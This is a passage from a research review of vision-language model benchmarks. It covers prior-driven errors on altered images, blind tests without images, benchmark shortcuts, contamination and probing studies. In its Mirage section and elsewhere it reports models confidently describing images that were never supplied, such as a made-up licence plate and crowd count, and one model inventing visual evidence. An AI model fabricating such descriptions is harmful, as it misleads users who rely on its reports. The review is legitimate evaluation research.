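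The poor results for attributes are consistent with the good results for colour because the attribute group also includes materials, temperatures and physical states, which a picture may show only indirectly. One question is about the density of a piece of foam, with "dense and heavy" and "light and airy" among the options. A photograph cannot show weight, so a model has to infer it from the foam's appearance, and general knowledge about foam is a reasonable starting point.

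*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents ContraSense, a test that covers a wider range of oddities, including floating pianos and burning ice. GPT-4.1, the best of eight older models, scored 60%, compared with 96% for people. Six of the eight models did worst on objects with an unusual state or function, such as the burning ice.

However, these scores are of little use for judging individual features, because each picture comes with six questions about such things as colour, number and position, and its score is that of its worst-answered question. A model can recognise that a piano is floating and still get no credit because it misjudged the colour of something else. The gap between ordinary and unusual pictures is also partly artificial, because Lin and colleagues gave the ordinary pictures an easier final question, which models answered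 correctly about 95% of the time even when random noise replaced the picture.

Ma and colleagues used rare but possible scenes, mostly to avoid confusing expectation with reasoning about the impossible. They sorted 4,500 questions by the kind of knowledge involved. For the questions each model got wrong without the picture, they measured how often it gave the same answer after seeing the picture. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash repeated their wrong answers on 12% to 13% of such questions about physical properties, but on 35% to 38% of those about science and mathematics.

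The boy's wrong sum belongs to the mathematical group. A model that reports 114 instead of the 110 he wrote may be relying on a strong expectation, since 114 is the correct result. But it may also have misinterpreted the task and solved the sum itself. That second explanation doesn't apply to a recoloured banana, where there is no problem to solve.

### Famous illusions and familiar games

Sometimes a model recognises the whole picture as a well-known example and gives the answer that goes with that example. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested this by pairing ten famous optical illusions with similar pictures that lacked the trick. For example, Ullman replaced arrows that look unequal but have the same length with arrows of plainly different lengths, and replaced the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck.

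The three strongest of eight models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, treated most of the harmless pictures as illusions. When the question began with "In the following visual illusion", they treated nearly all of them that way. The other five models often failed even on simple control pictures, so their results are harder to interpret. Ten pictures of each type are enough to show that the mistake occurs, but too few to give a reliable rate. Vo and colleagues later found the same pattern in a larger set, where models gave the textbook answer to about three quarters of the modified illusions.

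Ullman suspects that models match a picture to similar ones from training. The question may matter too, since the three strongest models described some of the control pictures as illusions even though Ullman had not designed them to look like any. A question such as "Which is brighter, the square marked A or the square marked B?" is typical of discussions of illusions and might be enough to prompt the familiar answer.

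*Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) separated the effect of words from that of pictures more cleanly. Its test, VLM-Fix, shows models finished games of Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four, Reversi, and Dots and Boxes. The prompt gives either the normal rule or its opposite, such as "the player with fewer pieces wins", and asks who won or lost. The boards are the same under both rules, so any difference in accuracy must come from how the model applies the rule.

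Fourteen models averaged 67.1% under the normal rules and 52.5% under the inverted ones, where random guessing would give 50%. Every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse under the inverted rules.

We can estimate how often a model ignored the inversion. Suppose that it reads the board equally well under both rules, and that *p* is its accuracy under the normal ones. On a share *f* of the inverted questions, it applies the normal rule anyway. There are only two players, so this turns what would have been a right answer into a wrong one, and the reverse:

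accuracy under inverted rules = (1 − *f*) × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% and 76.4%, which gives an *f* of about 15%. Molmo2-8B, an open model, scored 71.5% and 42.1%, which gives an *f* of about 68%.

Alam then replaced "winner" and "loser" with the invented words "KAP" and "POM". This raised average accuracy under the inverted rules to 63.1%, close to the 65.4% under the normal ones. Explaining that KAP means a favourable outcome and POM an unfavourable one lowered it to 53.5%. The models could therefore read the boards and apply the inverted rules about as well as the normal ones, as long as the labels weren't associated with winning. The gap between normal and inverted rules also remained when Alam gave the boards as text instead of images, at 69.2% against 58.6%, so this failure has little to do with vision.

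### How the question changes what a wrong answer proves

When a model wrongly answers a neutral question about a picture of a five-legged dog, the error suggests that the expectation came from recognising the dog, because the question's wording doesn't supply it. Other tests put the expectation into the wording or compare answers to the same question across several pictures.

ViLP, which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024, does both. Each question comes with three pictures. One supports the answer that people would guess without looking, and the other two support different answers. A model that gives the expected answer to all three isn't using the pictures properly. In one version, a statement before the question reinforces the expectation. A wrong answer in that version may show only that the model trusted the statement, so the version without the statement is better evidence about expectations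 learned in training.

VLind-Bench, by Lee and colleagues (2025), is stricter about what counts as an error from expectation. In the first three of its four stages, a model must show that it knows the relevant fact, can recognise the objects, and can accept an unusual situation when the text describes it. The fourth stage tests the model on the unusual picture alone, and its answer counts only if it passed the first three. This rules out several other explanations for an error, such as not knowing what is normal or refusing to accept anything strange. But the model may still have missed the alteration, because recognising an object is easier than noticing how someone has altered it. Models also pass the early stages on different items, so their final scores cover different pictures.

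HallusionBench (2024) pairs original pictures with edited ones and asks questions whose answers differ between the two. These pairs expose a model that always says "yes", but a low score can still be ambiguous. As Ullman points out for the illusions, the model may have misjudged the originals or mistaken the edited versions for them, which are very different failures.

CDH-Bench also asks the same question about the ordinary and altered pictures, but its yes-or-no version names both possibilities, as in "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?" The right answer for the altered picture is always "no." In multiple choice, Gemini 3.1 Pro did 7.3 points worse on the altered pictures than on the ordinary ones. In the yes-or-no version it did slightly better on the altered pictures, with 90.3% right compared with 87.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may lean towards "no" when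 a question seems inconsistent, which could raise its score on the altered pictures even if expectation still affects it.

Chen and colleagues also argue that multiple choice makes models more likely to fall back on expectation, because the usual answer competes directly with the right one. The average drop was 25.2 points in multiple choice, compared with 16.4 points for yes-or-no questions. But guessing gives the right answer half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four, which leaves less room for a drop in the yes-or-no scores. A standard correction is:

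corrected score = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

After this correction, the drops are about 34 and 33 points, so the difference almost disappears. The correction assumes that a model guesses at random when it doesn't know, which is doubtful when so many errors match the usual answer. Still, the raw difference is weak evidence that multiple choice makes models rely more on expectation.

Wording can also make a test too easy. Some multiple-choice questions in CDH-Bench begin with "What is unusual about", which is a cue to look for something odd. Ma and colleagues excluded such questions from their own test for this reason. They also excluded ambiguous questions, such as "What color is the watermelon?" A model that answers "green" might be describing the rind correctly when the expected answer is the colour of the flesh.

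### Why might colour hold when numbers give way?

Models may overlook small changes. An extra leg takes up only a small part of the picture, whereas recolouring affects a whole object. The other features don't fit this explanation very well. Turning an object to face upwards also affects all of it, yet Qwen3-VL-32B lost 47 points on direction and only about 22 on colour. Lin and colleagues removed pictures in which the relevant object was small, and the models still did poorly. But every one of these comparisons changes the feature as well as the area, so the effect of area remains a guess. A better test would alter the same feature over regions of different sizes, for example by recolouring the tip of a strawberry, then half of it, then all of it.

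The need to count is a more promising explanation, because legs produced by far the lowest scores in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. But it can't fully explain the errors, since models also answered from expectation about direction and position. The problem isn't a general inability to count either, as Qwen3-VL-32B was right about 93.8% of the plain drawings, with up to eight circles, but only 4.2% of the altered animals, with at most five legs. However, legs are harder to count than circles because they can overlap and differ in appearance, and the model also miscounted them on about a third of the ordinary animals.

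A broader version of this idea is that expectation has more influence when a model must combine information from several parts of the picture. A model can get a strawberry's colour from almost any patch of it, but needs more than one patch to count a dog's legs or tell which of two objects is larger. This would explain why all three models in Visual CounterFact lost more accuracy on size than on colour. Image generators seem to have difficulty with the same features. After checking their altered pictures, Wang and colleagues kept about 90% of those with a new colour or shape, but only 36% to 51% of those with a new number, position or direction. However, some of the rejected pictures were merely unclear, and nobody has tested this broader idea directly.

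The strength of the expectation should also matter, because a stronger prior has more weight under Bayes' rule. Colour expectations may often be weak, since strawberries are green before they ripen, and toys and drawings come in any colour. For many of the objects in Visual CounterFact, Golovanevsky and colleagues required only that 30% of the people in an earlier survey had mentioned the colour. Expectations about how many legs a dog has may be stronger, because real dogs with five legs are much rarer than oddly coloured objects.

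To test this, researchers would need to measure how strong each expectation is on a common scale and check whether that strength predicts the errors. Ma and colleagues recorded the probability that open models assigned to each answer without the picture, which would make this test possible. But they compared the kinds of knowledge only by how often models kept their original answer.

The best evidence that expectation itself matters comes from VLM-Fix. Replacing "winner" with "KAP" removes most of the difference in results between normal and inverted rules, even though the board and any counting stay the same. But this test concerns the meaning of a word, and we don't know whether weakening a model's expectation about dogs would make it count their legs correctly.

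## How well do models score without the image?

A blind test gives the model the question and any answer options, but no image. If the model answers correctly, it must have relied on the wording, on knowledge from training or on luck. Researchers have run blind tests since the first large datasets of questions about images appeared, and the scores have often been high.

### The first datasets and their repairs

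*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the dataset that made visual question answering a standard task, with about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. The team expected that answering the questions would usually take a more detailed understanding of an image than writing a caption does.

Many of the answers were easy to guess. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" was right for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%, because people wrote the questions while looking at the picture and rarely asked about objects that weren't in it.

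To fix this, Goyal and colleagues gave each question a second picture with a different answer. Workers chose it from 24 pictures similar to the original, looking for one where the question still made sense but the answer changed. A text-only model gives the same answer for both pictures, so it can be right about at most one. On the original dataset, a text-only model scored 48.2% and the best model with images scored 60.4%. When trained and tested on the balanced version, they scored 43.0% and 59.1%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 16.

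For 22% of the questions, however, the workers found no suitable second picture. Sometimes the object was too small to appear in the similar pictures, and sometimes the usual answer was too common, as when workers needed a banana that wasn't yellow. The method therefore could not test some of the strongest expectations, which is why later tests such as VLMBias altered pictures instead of searching for them.

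Even after balancing, a model could still gain by learning which answers were common in the training questions, because the same answers were common in the test questions. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) rearranged the questions to prevent this and called the result VQA-CP. They grouped questions by their opening words and their answer, then put each whole group into the training set or the test set. For example, if the "What color is the" questions answered "white" went into training, the test set contained such questions only with other answers, such as "black".

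On the rearranged questions, a text-only model fell from 43.0% to 16.0%. The winner of a 2016 competition, which also received the images, fell from 59.7% to 36.3%. Having the images hardly helped that model count once the usual numbers stopped being right. On questions about numbers, it scored 37.5% before the change, against 31.0% for the text-only model, and 12.0% afterwards, against 11.6%.

VQA-CP is a harsh test because the answers a model has learned to expect are usually wrong. It measures how heavily a model relies on answer frequencies but not how well the model would do under ordinary conditions. The method also works only when researchers control the training data. Developers now train models on vast collections of text and images, and as Brown, Yang and colleagues note in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), most newer tests have no training set to rearrange.

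### From answer frequencies to general knowledge

The text-only models of 2016 had learned little beyond what was in the dataset. Modern language models have also learned about physics, medicine and animals. For example, one question in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, depends on the fact that falcons catch prey with their feet, so a model can answer it without the picture.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MMEVALPRO*, compared models with and without images on ScienceQA, MMMU and one other test. On their sample of MMMU, which consists of university-level questions, GPT-4o scored 54.9% with the images and 46.1% without them. By their count, the image is unnecessary for 43% of ScienceQA questions but only 3% of MMMU questions, so unnecessary images can't explain the high MMMU score without images. They suggest that the questions had leaked into training data and that language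 models make good educated guesses.

One response was to filter out questions that language models could answer without the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) did this to build MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions from six existing tests. People then reviewed every question that remained. A text-only model could solve more than half of ScienceQA, one of the six tests. *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) reports that only 69 of MMStar's questions came from it.

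The filter worked, at least at first. The best of 16 models scored under 60% on MMStar with images. When Brown and colleagues later gave the questions to a small text-only model, Qwen2-7B, it scored 24.2%, about the same as random guessing.

But such a filter removes only the questions that particular models can guess at a particular time. MMMU-Pro is a version of MMMU that leaves out questions text-only models could answer. Yet three leading models of 2025 answered between 45% and 50% of its questions correctly without the image, where random guessing would give 25%. They may be better at guessing than the models used for filtering, or they may have seen the questions in training, since the test is public.

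For each original question, Huang and colleagues added one about what the picture shows and one about the knowledge needed, and gave credit only if a model got all three right. On the MMMU questions, GPT-4o's score fell to 25.1% with images and 8.7% without. Its score with images was 2.9 times its score without them, compared with 1.2 times on the original questions alone.

Part of that change comes from requiring three correct answers instead of one. If a model had the same chance of getting each question right, and its successes were independent, its score would be the cube of the original. By our calculation, that alone would give about 17% with images and 10% without, a ratio of 1.7. The rest of the increase suggests that the added questions depend more on the image.

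### Descriptions of pictures that don't exist

A blind test with answer options doesn't show whether the model has noticed that the picture is missing. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mirage* with Phantom-0, a set of 200 open questions about pictures that don't exist. The set has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including medical scans, birds, circuit diagrams and licence plates. They sent the questions as plain text, without any other instructions.

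A mirage is a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. The mirage rate is the share of replies that neither mention the missing image nor express any uncertainty. It averaged more than 60% across the models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The replies were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of 98 people. When asked which celestial object an image showed, Gemini 3 Pro described Mars, GPT-4.1 described Saturn, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon. The models also gave diagnoses for missing medical images, which a later section discusses.

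The rate depends on the prompt. An instruction to base statements "on the visual evidence in the data" raised it to between 90% and 100% for most models. Telling the model that the message had one attachment also raised it sharply. The attachment result is less troubling, because the statement was false and a model has some reason to believe what a user says about an attachment. The runs without added instructions are more informative, although the researchers still added "Answer based on the image" to some ambiguous questions.

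These rates are probably higher than what people encounter in everyday use. Asadi and colleagues tested the models through programming interfaces, and found that the makers' own chat applications flagged missing images more often. They also defined mirages broadly. GPT-5 checked each reply for doubt or a mention of the missing image, and any reply with neither counted as a mirage, even a one-word answer that described nothing.

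### How much accuracy survives

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six established tests, with and without the images. The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Three of the tests cover general subjects: MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME, the last two with videos. The others are VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical exam questions). The prompts stayed the same in the blind runs, so they still referred to an image. For each model and test, the researchers calculated a mirage score:

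mirage score = accuracy without the image ÷ accuracy with the image

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99% and were highest for medical tests.

The trouble with this measure is that it doesn't subtract chance. VQA-RAD consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that tosses a coin gets half of them right. If it scores 80% with the scans and 50% without them, its mirage score is 62.5%, even though the text told it nothing. A better measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that survives:

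share kept = (accuracy without the image − chance) ÷ (accuracy with the image − chance)

The coin-tossing model keeps 0%. We can calculate this percentage for three models on three tests from the numbers Asadi and colleagues published. Chance is 20% on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which have five options per question, and 25% on MMMU-Pro, which has four.

| Test | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Above-chance accuracy kept |
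|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
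| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

The average mirage score in the table is 63%, but models keep an average of 47% of their above-chance accuracy without the image. That is still a lot for tests that are supposed to measure vision.

The table also conflicts with one of the paper's main claims. Asadi and colleagues report that every model, on every test, scored more without images than it gained from having them. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them, and on MedXpertQA-MM it scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points. The table's blind scores come from the paper's description of a later step, so they may belong to a separate run. Either way, the model that did best with images did worst without them, so the headline average obscures large differences between models.

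The wording of a blind test also affects scores. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on the same three tests, but told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy fell in 23 of 30 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

They conclude that a model picks up on hidden patterns in the test when it assumes there is an image, but doesn't use them when it knowingly guesses. That is possible, but they tested only one model and did not examine its internal states, a subject covered in a later section. The instruction also asked the model to write down its reasons, which could have changed its answers in other ways. There is stronger support for the practical lesson that a blind test that tells the model to guess may underestimate how well it can score without the image.

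### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA is a test with about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, on 100,000 of the public training questions with the X-rays removed. On questions outside its training set, the model outscored every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

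The language model probably hadn't memorised the test questions, because it came out about nine months before ReXVQA. It must instead have learned patterns in how the questions and answer options were written. VQA-CP exposed this problem in 2017, showing that a model can score well by learning patterns that the training and test questions share.

The result shows that a model can score high on this test without any ability to read an X-ray. It doesn't show that the leading vision-language models were using these patterns, since they had no special training on ReXVQA. The comparison with radiologists is weak evidence about medical skill, because the radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source and presumably tried to answer from the X-rays.

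### Removing the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues also proposed B-Clean, a way of cleaning existing tests. Researchers first give the test without images to all the models they want to compare. They discard every question that at least one model answers correctly, then compare the models on the remaining questions, this time with images. The table shows accuracy with images before and after this cleaning.

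| Test | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

It is tempting to read the second number in each pair as the model's true visual ability. But the filter discards many good questions by luck. Suppose that three models guess independently at five-option questions whose text gives nothing away. The chance that at least one of them is right is:

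1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%

B-Clean would therefore remove about 49% of the questions in a good test, or 58% if each question had four options. In practice it removed 74% to 77% of the questions in the three tests, and we can't tell which of the removed questions really gave the answer away.

MicroVQA shows little sign of a distinct group of questions that are easy to answer without the image. If it had such a group, the three models would tend to answer the same questions correctly without the image. Given the blind scores in the earlier table, 79% of the questions would be answered correctly by at least one model if the models' successes were unrelated. The actual figure was 77%, so their successes overlapped only slightly more than chance predicts. The overlap was clearer on MedXpertQA-MM (82% expected, 74% found) and MMMU-Pro (85% expected, 75% found).

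The discarded questions also include many that the models needed the image to answer. Gemini 3 Pro got about 717 MicroVQA questions right with images and 335 without. B-Clean kept only about 56 of the 717 and discarded the other 661. Gemini 3 Pro had answered at most 335 of those 661 without images, so the image must have helped it with at least 326. B-Clean therefore removed about 85% of the improvement that images had brought.

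B-Clean keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. Suppose the wording strongly favours option B. B-Clean discards the question if B is right, because the models choose it without the image, and keeps it if B is wrong, because they all fail. The cleaned test therefore has an unusually high share of these misleading questions. A model that ignored the images and repeated its answers from the filtering step would score zero, well below chance.

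This may explain the very low scores on MicroVQA. GPT-5.1 got about 37 of the 240 remaining questions right, when random guessing would get 48. Its expectations from the text may have led it to wrong answers even when it had the image. However, the filter also tends to keep very hard questions and questions whose official answer is mistaken, because models get these wrong without the image too.

Asadi and colleagues say that scores on a cleaned test are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. They stress that the ranking changed on two of the three tests. In both, the second and third models swapped places, and they now differ by about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM. More notably, GPT-5.1's eight-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro disappeared, though the filter's side effects could have contributed.

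### Where correct blind answers come from

Models can answer correctly without an image by using knowledge of the subject, eliminating options, or relying on patterns learned from the dataset or earlier exposure to the questions. Trying to separate these explanations is useful because they call for different remedies.

*VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) examines how well models can answer using subject knowledge and elimination, with 2,548 questions from Vietnamese school exams, driving tests and IQ tests. Five commercial models averaged 51.47% without the pictures, compared with 25.92% for guessing. They averaged about 72.7% with the pictures, so by our measure they kept 55% of their above-chance accuracy when the pictures were removed.

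The researchers then sorted two models' blind answers by the reasoning each model gave. They attributed 63% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers and 78% of Gemini 3 Pro's to subject knowledge or the elimination of implausible options. Guesses made up another 29% of Claude's answers and 5% of Gemini's. About 7% of the questions did not need the picture.

This breakdown doesn't separate knowledge from elimination, and the two are often used together. A student who knows enough chemistry to rule out two of four options has a 50% chance of guessing the right one. The breakdown also relies on the models' own explanations of how they reached their answers, which may be unreliable, since these models also describe pictures they never received.

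Dang and colleagues also tried a more cautious filter than B-Clean, removing only the 497 questions that all five models answered correctly without the image. Five random guessers would all be right on about one in 1,000 four-option questions, so luck accounts for almost none of these. Average accuracy on the full task fell from 66.8% to 62.8%, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. However, this filter keeps questions that four of the five models can answer without the image.

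Patterns in a dataset are harder to detect, because an ordinary blind test may not reveal them. Brown and colleagues measure how much a model could learn from them. They split a test's questions into five parts, train a text-only Qwen2-7B on four of them, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once. Comparing the result with the same model's score before training separates what it already knew from what it learned from the test's questions.

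| Test | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth and position) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability that the model gives to the right answer. The gains come from unrounded scores.)

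VSI-Bench and CV-Bench have the largest gains. Both use questions generated from templates, which left strong regularities. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2", which was also so often right in 2015. In CV-Bench questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of 64 cases and a bookcase in none of 42. Dishwashers are all about the same size, so a model can estimate the size of one without seeing it.

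On MMMU, the model learned almost nothing from the other questions, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge acquired in training. They also found that using a larger language model raised the LLaVA-OneVision family's MMMU scores more than adding the images did. On VSI-Bench, a larger language model did not raise scores without the images.

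The results also show that ordinary blind tests can underestimate how well a model can learn to answer a benchmark's questions without the image. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored close to chance on both MMStar (24.2) and the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench (25.5). Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

Such patterns can make training look more useful than it is. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made from the VSI-Bench templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so most of the improvement may have come from learning typical answers rather than from better spatial understanding.

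They then removed the 54% of VSI-Bench questions whose answers were easiest to predict from statistics. The trained model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with the videos fell only from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap widened from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average. B-Clean has no such comparison, so it is unclear how much of its effect came from choosing the right questions.

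A small gain doesn't prove that a test is free of patterns, because a stronger model might find more. Removing questions can also create new patterns, and Brown and colleagues did not repeat the check on their reduced test.

Contamination is the hardest source to measure. In VMMU, about 10% of Gemini 3 Pro's blind answers included a claim to remember the question. Dang and colleagues checked all 253 claims and could match only 56 to the original exams, about 2% of the test. Answers with such a claim were right 54% of the time, compared with 68% for answers that relied on knowledge and elimination. Removing the 56 questions changed the average score by less than a tenth of a point.

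This rules out openly remembered questions as a major cause, but a model may have trained on a question without showing it in its output. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the test in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The model may have trained on the questions, or the name may have helped it recall what questions of that type are like.

Test designers can make answers much harder to guess. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 522 picture and video tasks that people can do intuitively, such as judging whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. The tasks require no specialist knowledge, and models answer in their own words, so there are no options to eliminate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos but 6.6% without them.

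The model had three attempts at each task. Without the images, it succeeded at least once on 67 tasks but all three times on only four. Even those four may be luck, since random guessing on 77 questions with two choices each would get about 67 right at least once and about ten right every time.

The blind score of 6.6% is not directly comparable with the higher scores on other tests, because Guo and colleagues told the model not to guess if it lacked information, while Asadi and colleagues left it to assume that an image was there. Despite being told not to guess, the model sometimes did. When asked what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, it correctly answered a flood or mudflow, but made up uprooted trees and broken logs as evidence.

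### Why blind success doesn't mean the model ignores images

A model that can answer a question without the picture may still use the picture when it has one. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the colour of a sidewalk. The picture contains the evidence, but "gray" is a good guess from the question and options alone. If a model answers "gray" both with and without the picture, we can't tell whether it looked. We would have to test it with a picture of a sidewalk in an unexpected colour, such as red.

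In tests with recoloured objects by Golovanevsky and colleagues, models usually recognised a blue strawberry as blue, which suggests that models often do use the image in such cases. Asadi and colleagues also state that they do not claim models never use images.

Dang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing each model's mistakes with the answers it gave without the image. On average, 42% of a model's mistakes with the image repeated its answer without it. Dang and colleagues interpret these as cases in which the model answered from expectation instead of from the image.

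But some of these matches would happen anyway. A four-option question has three wrong answers, so if a model answered wrongly without the image and then picked a wrong answer at random with it, the two would match a third of the time. A model that uses the image may also repeat a wrong answer for other reasons, such as a common calculation error. The 42% is therefore only weak evidence that models ignore the image.

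A low blind score can also be misleading, because a blind test misses any expectation that depends on recognising what is pictured, such as the expectation that a dog has four legs.

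## Do models miss the alteration, or see it and disregard it?

A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs may have failed to detect the fifth leg, or it may have detected the leg and answered from expectation anyway. If the image encoder loses the information about the fifth leg, researchers should find no trace of it in the encoder's output, and no change of prompt should help. If the encoder keeps that information, they should be able to find it in the output, and weakening the expectation should be enough to get the right answer.

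In an intermediate case, the encoder may keep information about the leg in a form that the language model cannot use, so the model would miscount even if it had no expectation about the number of legs. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), which deals with optical illusions, lists causes of all these kinds, from low image resolution to the dominance of language priors.

### What the image encoder keeps

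Vo and colleagues looked for the fifth leg with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal vectors. The probe multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold:

answer "five" if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b* > 0, otherwise "four"

Training adjusts only the probe's weights *w* and constant *b*, not the network. Because the probe is so simple, it can succeed only if the vectors already separate the two kinds of picture.

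Researchers probed LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model whose language model has half a billion parameters. They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs, trained the probe on 5,598 and tested it on 696. For comparison, they did the same with plain drawings of four or five rectangles.

| | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| Probe after the connector | 91.24% | 98.41% |
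| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08% | 100% |
| The model's own answers | 49.71% | 65.52% |

The model said "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals, although its encoder's output distinguished them from four-legged ones almost perfectly. So its wrong answers can't be explained simply by the encoder losing information about the extra leg.

Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides the evidence with memorised knowledge. The results for rectangles make that less certain. There is no reason to expect four rectangles rather than five, and a probe on the last layer separated the two perfectly, yet the model answered correctly only 65.52% of the time, where chance is 50%. The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's is 34 points for rectangles and 39 for animals. Most of the gap for animals could therefore come from a general difficulty in using visual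 information, and only the rest from expectation.

This probe also has limits. It learned from thousands of labelled examples, so it may have found information that the model never learned to use. Its input was an average of many vectors, but the model computes its answer from the last vector in the sequence, which that information may not have reached.

The probe may not be counting either. The image generator put the extra leg in the middle of the body, so the probe could have detected a leg there. It could also have detected traces of editing, because Vo and colleagues' procedure edits only the five-legged pictures. The rectangles rule out editing traces, but a fifth rectangle also changes how much of the picture is filled.

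### Evidence that doesn't reach the answer

Larger tests support the idea that models fail to use visual information they have. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) used six tasks that depend on vision, such as deciding which of four marked points corresponds to a reference point. Vision-language models often scored near chance, although their image encoders held the information needed. Probes at every layer of the language model were about as accurate as the encoder, which suggests that the information was not lost in those layers. Adjusting the prompt helped only a little. Fu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret visual representations.

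Matching points takes little knowledge of the world. These failures therefore resemble the one with the rectangles, where a model has the evidence and doesn't use it, but no familiar subject is tempting it towards another answer. (The models did have some habits to fall back on, as their choices among the options resembled those they made without the picture.)

Another approach is to measure attention, the mechanism by which one token draws information from others. Alzahrani and colleagues marked the altered part of each CounterCount picture by hand, then measured the attention from the last token, which produces the answer, to the image tokens covering that part. Per image token, this attention was 35.2% higher in Qwen3-VL-8B and 19.6% higher in Gemma-3-4B when the answer was right than when it was wrong.

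This might mean that models go wrong because they pay too little attention to the altered part. But a large, clear part could attract more attention and also be easier to count, with neither causing the other. To test this, Alzahrani and colleagues doubled or tripled the weight of the marked tokens in selected attention heads, before the network rescaled the weights to add up to one. Accuracy on the altered pictures rose by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models. That gain is small compared with the 42 points that models lose between ordinary and altered pictures, especially since the researchers supplied the location of the altered part and reported the best of 12 settings for each model. Either too little attention is a small part of the problem, or this is a crude way to correct it.

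Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that the deeper layers of several model families often attend to the relevant region even when the answer is wrong. In an example from Vo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was shown an Audi badge with a fifth ring. It attended strongly to all five rings but answered "4". Vo and colleagues show a handful of such pictures and don't report how often this happens.

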